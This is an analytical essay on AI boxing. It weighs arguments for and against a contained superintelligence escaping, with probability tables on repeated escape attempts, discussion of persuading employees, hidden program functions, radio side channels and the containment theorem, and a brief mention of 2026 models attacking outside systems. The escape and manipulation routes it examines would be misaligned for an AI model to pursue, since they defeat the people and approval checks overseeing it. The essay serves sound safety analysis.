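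More robots would make a boxed AI less dependent on people, even if it controlled none of the robots at first. At present, an employee who wants to build something the AI has designed has to involve other people, who may ask questions. In a factory full of general-purpose robots, the same employee could send the design straight to the machines, so the AI would need only that employee's agreement. If the employee then let the AI direct the robots itself, and nobody could easily take that control back, the AI would have a physical foothold.

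Automated laboratories pose a similar problem because they can run experiments with fewer people and less delay. Luuk discusses them as an objection and replies that restricting an AI's control and knowledge would remain effective even if they did shorten experiments. Luuk also points out that running many experiments in parallel produces more results but often doesn't help when each test depends on the last. For example, builders usually wait 28 days to measure the strength of new concrete. A laboratory could test 1,000 mixtures in that time, but ten rounds of improvement, each based on the last, would still take more than nine months.

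A laboratory that accepts orders over the internet also separates the person who requests an experiment from the people who run it. An employee could send it the AI's instructions and get the results back without any scientist considering what the experiment was for. The boxed AI's operators can prevent this by requiring a scientist who understands each experiment to approve it, and the laboratory can decline orders whose purpose its staff don't understand.

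## Is either side entitled to a guarantee?

A scientist who has to approve each experiment will probably stop some harmful ones, but nobody can guarantee that the scientist will stop them all. Some writers are sure that a clever enough AI will get out of any box, and others are just as sure that a computer with no arms and no internet connection can do only what people let it do. Both views allow no exceptions, so they need much stronger support than a claim about what might happen.

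### Four claims in one

"The AI would talk its way out" sounds like a single claim, but it combines four:

1. Some output exists that would lead people to free the AI.
2. The AI could find that output.
3. It would work on the people who guard this AI, under the rules they follow.
4. It would work before anyone noticed and stopped it.

The terminal in the locked room can show any page of text, and the number of possible pages has more than 900 digits. At least one of them could probably persuade the head of the group to approve an internet connection.

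But the AI may be unable to find an output that would work, even if one exists. Suppose a thief knows that some ten-digit code opens a safe. A brilliant thief is hardly better off than a stupid one, because a wrong code gives no hint about the right one. If the safe locks after three wrong codes, either thief's chance is three in ten billion. People can give hints, as when an employee replies "not without a better firewall" and so tells the AI what to try next. Intelligence therefore helps much more with people than with safes, though nobody knows how much more.

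An output that would free the AI in one setting may also fail in another. The players who gave in during the AI-box games had sole authority to open the box. The same words might achieve nothing if an engineer from another department had to install the cable. If a plan takes two years, somebody may discover its purpose before it is complete.

Suppose the four claims have probabilities of 99%, 50%, 20% and 50%, each given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 5%, so arguing only that a suitable output exists shows very little. But 5% is a very high chance of disaster, and the AI may be able to try more than once.

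### Does "sooner or later" follow?

Bostrom argued in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, that a boxed AI could try one escape route after another. If people put it inside a secure software environment, it might find a bug, as human hackers often do. If they unplug the network cable, it might persuade an employee to help, as hackers also do. Or it might give them the blueprint for an attractive technology with a side effect it had planned. Bostrom said that "sooner or later, it will out" and concluded that we shouldn't be confident of keeping a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever.

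The warning against confidence in containment is a much weaker claim than the prediction of escape that follows it. A 10% chance of escape would justify the warning, but the prediction would be justified only if the chance were close to 100%.

Repeated attempts can produce a chance that high. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failure has no consequences for the system. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

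Now suppose half of all failed attempts lead the company to shut the system down for good. By the formula used earlier for repeated persuasion, the chance that the system ever succeeds is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, even with no other limit on the number of attempts.

| Situation | Chance that the system ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts, and failure costs nothing | 99.4% |
| No limit on attempts, but 1% of failures lead to shutdown | 84% |
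| No limit, and half of failures lead to shutdown | 9.5% |
| As above, and two people must agree, each deciding independently | 0.5% |
| As above, but arguments that persuade one person persuade the other 40% of the time | 3.9% |

Bostrom's prediction is therefore most plausible for attempts that people rarely notice, such as a program with a hidden function, and least plausible for open requests to break a rule.

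A second approver helps a lot, but if the same argument sways both people, the system's chance of success is higher than 0.5%. A second approver also helps less when the system can fail without consequences and try again. With 1,000 such attempts, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, even against two independent approvers.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, which could mislead in either direction. A system that could judge its own chances would try only when it was likely to succeed. But the 5% might partly reflect our ignorance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no argument would ever work on these employees, and a 50% chance that each attempt works 10% of the time. The first attempt still has a 5% chance overall, but 100 attempts without penalty now have only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because repeated attempts don't help if no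 argument would work.

Employees may also become more suspicious. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of succeeding, the overall chance of success would stay below 10% even if the system could keep trying forever without penalty.

The prediction looks more plausible if it is about the whole world. If 20 companies each ran a box with a 9.5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86%. If each company also had the two independent approvers, that chance would be about 10%.

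### Intelligence is not power

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence would give an AI much control. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligent AI might have as much power over us as a person has over a mouse, but it might have only as much as an elephant has over a mouse.

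The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave other examples in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could not have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier, however well he understood cats. An AI on a server would be similarly limited because it would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Einstein could use his arms, but he would have needed force to get the cat in, not his knowledge of physics. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus, but the emus scattered and most escaped.

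These examples are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but weaker evidence that an AI would usually fail. A cat doesn't ask Hawking for advice or install his software, as people might with an AI. Hawking could also have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and people worry that a boxed AI would recruit help in the same way. The emus did worse once Western Australia paid hunters a bounty for each bird, but that took money and a lot of hunters, so it also supports Cegłowski's view that power comes from more than cleverness.

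*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom never claimed that an AI would be all-powerful. Humans aren't all-powerful either, but they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. The reply also argues that the gap between an AI and people could be far larger than any gap between animals. If, like Vinge's prisoner, an AI thought a million times faster than a person, it could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

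Davis argued that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine could eventually do the same work. That is true, but saving time matters when an employee has to answer today. An extra century of thought could help a system find the right argument or design a better program, but the system would still lack new information and have to wait for the human approvals that Luuk calls chokepoints. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough needed a huge particle accelerator, having to build one might limit the AI.

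The reply's example of how much a lead in knowledge could matter is a person sent a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted, who might well become very powerful. But this traveller can bring equipment, which a boxed AI can't do. Cegłowski's counterpart is a group of Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, who would need centuries to start making microchips again. The boxed AI is somewhere between the two, because it has no equipment but does have six employees with a whole economy around them.

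*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over, including hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. A system with that much skill at manipulation could almost certainly get past six employees. That follows from the definition, so to settle the dispute we would still need evidence that a particular system had the skill.

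Davis doesn't promise safety either. He recommends an off switch that the machine can't reach, and wants ordinary, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons. Both measures would make it harder for an intelligent machine to gain power. But a switch is useful only if somebody decides to press it, and Davis accepts that something can always go wrong, or that a foolish person might give a machine control of its own switch.

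### Options that nobody listed

A more general reply to the sceptics is that people can't list everything a cleverer system might do, just as a cat doesn't know about sedatives. Bostrom suggested in the talk that an AI might use its own circuits to send radio signals, which a team could easily overlook if it had only unplugged the network cable.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out this reasoning without endorsing it. The argument is that restrictions fail by default against a powerful enough agent because there are so many ways around them. The agent could work through people and organisations, or through tools and copies of itself. It could interfere with the restrictions, since they are physical objects. Or it could do something its designers hadn't foreseen, since nobody fully understands physics or all the consequences of the laws we do know.

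This is a strong objection to anyone who says that a box is safe because they have thought of every way out. But being unable to rule out an escape doesn't show that one will happen. An unknown way out might be unknown to the AI as well, or might need equipment it doesn't have.

Operators don't always need a complete list of dangers, either. A terminal that can show only three answers blocks all other text, including text nobody has imagined. The remaining danger is that the terminal doesn't work as people think. For example, the timing of a reply might carry a message. Permitting only a few things is therefore much safer than forbidding a few, but it still depends on people understanding their equipment.

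A mathematical model could settle the matter only if it included the features that the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary argument about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If the worry is that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon can't resolve it. A model of containment would likewise have to include people who react to the AI, restrictions that are part of the world, and events that the designers didn't expect. To prove anything, experts would also have to work out nearly the best strategy for an AI in that model, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that the model would be too complicated for that.

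The calculations in the table above assume that we know what counts as an attempt and how often attempts succeed. They can therefore show that an argument for certain escape is invalid, but not that any real box is safe.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will harm people. This result looks like a guarantee that boxing must fail.

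The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly tell which will happen for every program and every input. This is the *halting problem*. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm-checker would solve it:

1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
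2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful if *T* stops.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker can't exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether the new program was harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

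To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI could run any program and take input as complicated as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Since that strategy would need the impossible checker, they conclude containment is impossible.

The proof is correct, but the word "otherwise" means that the strategy has to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A real operator can be more cautious and reject anything they can't show to be safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out. An operator could, for instance, accept only programs that a timer stops after an hour. Every program would then be certain to stop, though someone would still have to check what it does during the hour. An operator this cautious will also reject many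 harmless programs.

The theorem also concerns every possible program, whereas a company has to judge particular ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

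An example in the 2021 paper now illustrates the same point. A *busy beaver* is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No general procedure can identify every busy beaver, and in 2021 nobody knew whether the best machine found with five internal states was one, because about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that it was, though larger cases can still be hopelessly hard.

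CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The theorem wouldn't apply to a superintelligent system built this way, but many current AI agents write and run their own code. CSER also accepts that a system's behaviour may be unpredictable in practice even if it is predictable in principle. This unpredictability seems a more serious problem than the theorem for large language models, whose workings people understand poorly.

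A box can also work without predicting harm. An unplugged cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike, and staff who run the AI only for its designs can check each design without deciding what else the AI might do. The theorem gives no estimate of how often those checks would fail. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. An error rate of one in a trillion would fit that description, and most people would gladly accept it.

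Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in a first draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), that "such containment" was impossible. Their 2021 version changed this to the more careful "total containment" and added the passage about small error rates. They also note that we run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

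### Safe but useless

An operator can get a guarantee of sorts by letting nothing out of the box. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, call such an AI "safe but useless". Safety comes in degrees, as the bulldozer and the economic plan showed, but a company that accepts only outputs it can check gives up some benefits and keeps some risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company wants from the AI.

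Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that a related trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. They consider an AI that advises a defender and an attacker with directly opposed interests but can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same advice. In a large class of such games, the AI can't always give the defender enough information to find the best strategy without also giving the attacker enough to find theirs. The AI can avoid helping the attacker by doing nothing, but then it doesn't help the defender either.

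In one of their examples, a treasure is in one of two places, and each player picks one place to search. If both find it, they split it. With no advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender averages three quarters, because the attacker still guesses wrong half the time. If the AI tells both, they split the treasure and the defender is back to a half.

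The theorem concerns danger from the person who reads the AI's advice, whereas boxing is meant to guard against the AI itself. The theorem also assumes that the advice is public. Mattsson and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the AI can speak to the defender alone. A box with six known employees comes much closer to that than a public chatbot does, though an employee could still pass the advice on. So the theorem doesn't show that every useful box is dangerous.

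Competition is a bigger practical problem. If one company tightly restricts its AI, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more reckless company to gain control of the future with a less restricted one. Even if 19 of the 20 companies in the earlier example built perfect boxes, the twentieth could connect its system to everything. *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, a response to the talk, argues that even a box that never failed wouldn't remove the need to work out how to build a friendly AI, because somebody else might build an unfriendly one first.

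Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "They won't." They recall sceptics telling them, about fifteen years earlier, that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Now laboratories connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and companies sell assistants that read people's email, photos and calendars. Each new connection makes a product more useful, and there are far too many interactions for people to watch. The 2026 incidents fit this account, since every model that attacked outside systems could reach the internet.

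This is good evidence about what developers choose, but it doesn't show that a careful operator's box would fail. It does mean that a careful operator protects people only from its own system. A rule for every developer would reduce the pressure to loosen restrictions, if governments could enforce it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* thought they couldn't, because a country could secretly develop superintelligence with some computers and a few researchers in a basement. That looks less likely now that the most capable models need enormous data centres. But a smaller company can still take a model somebody else trained and connect it to anything.
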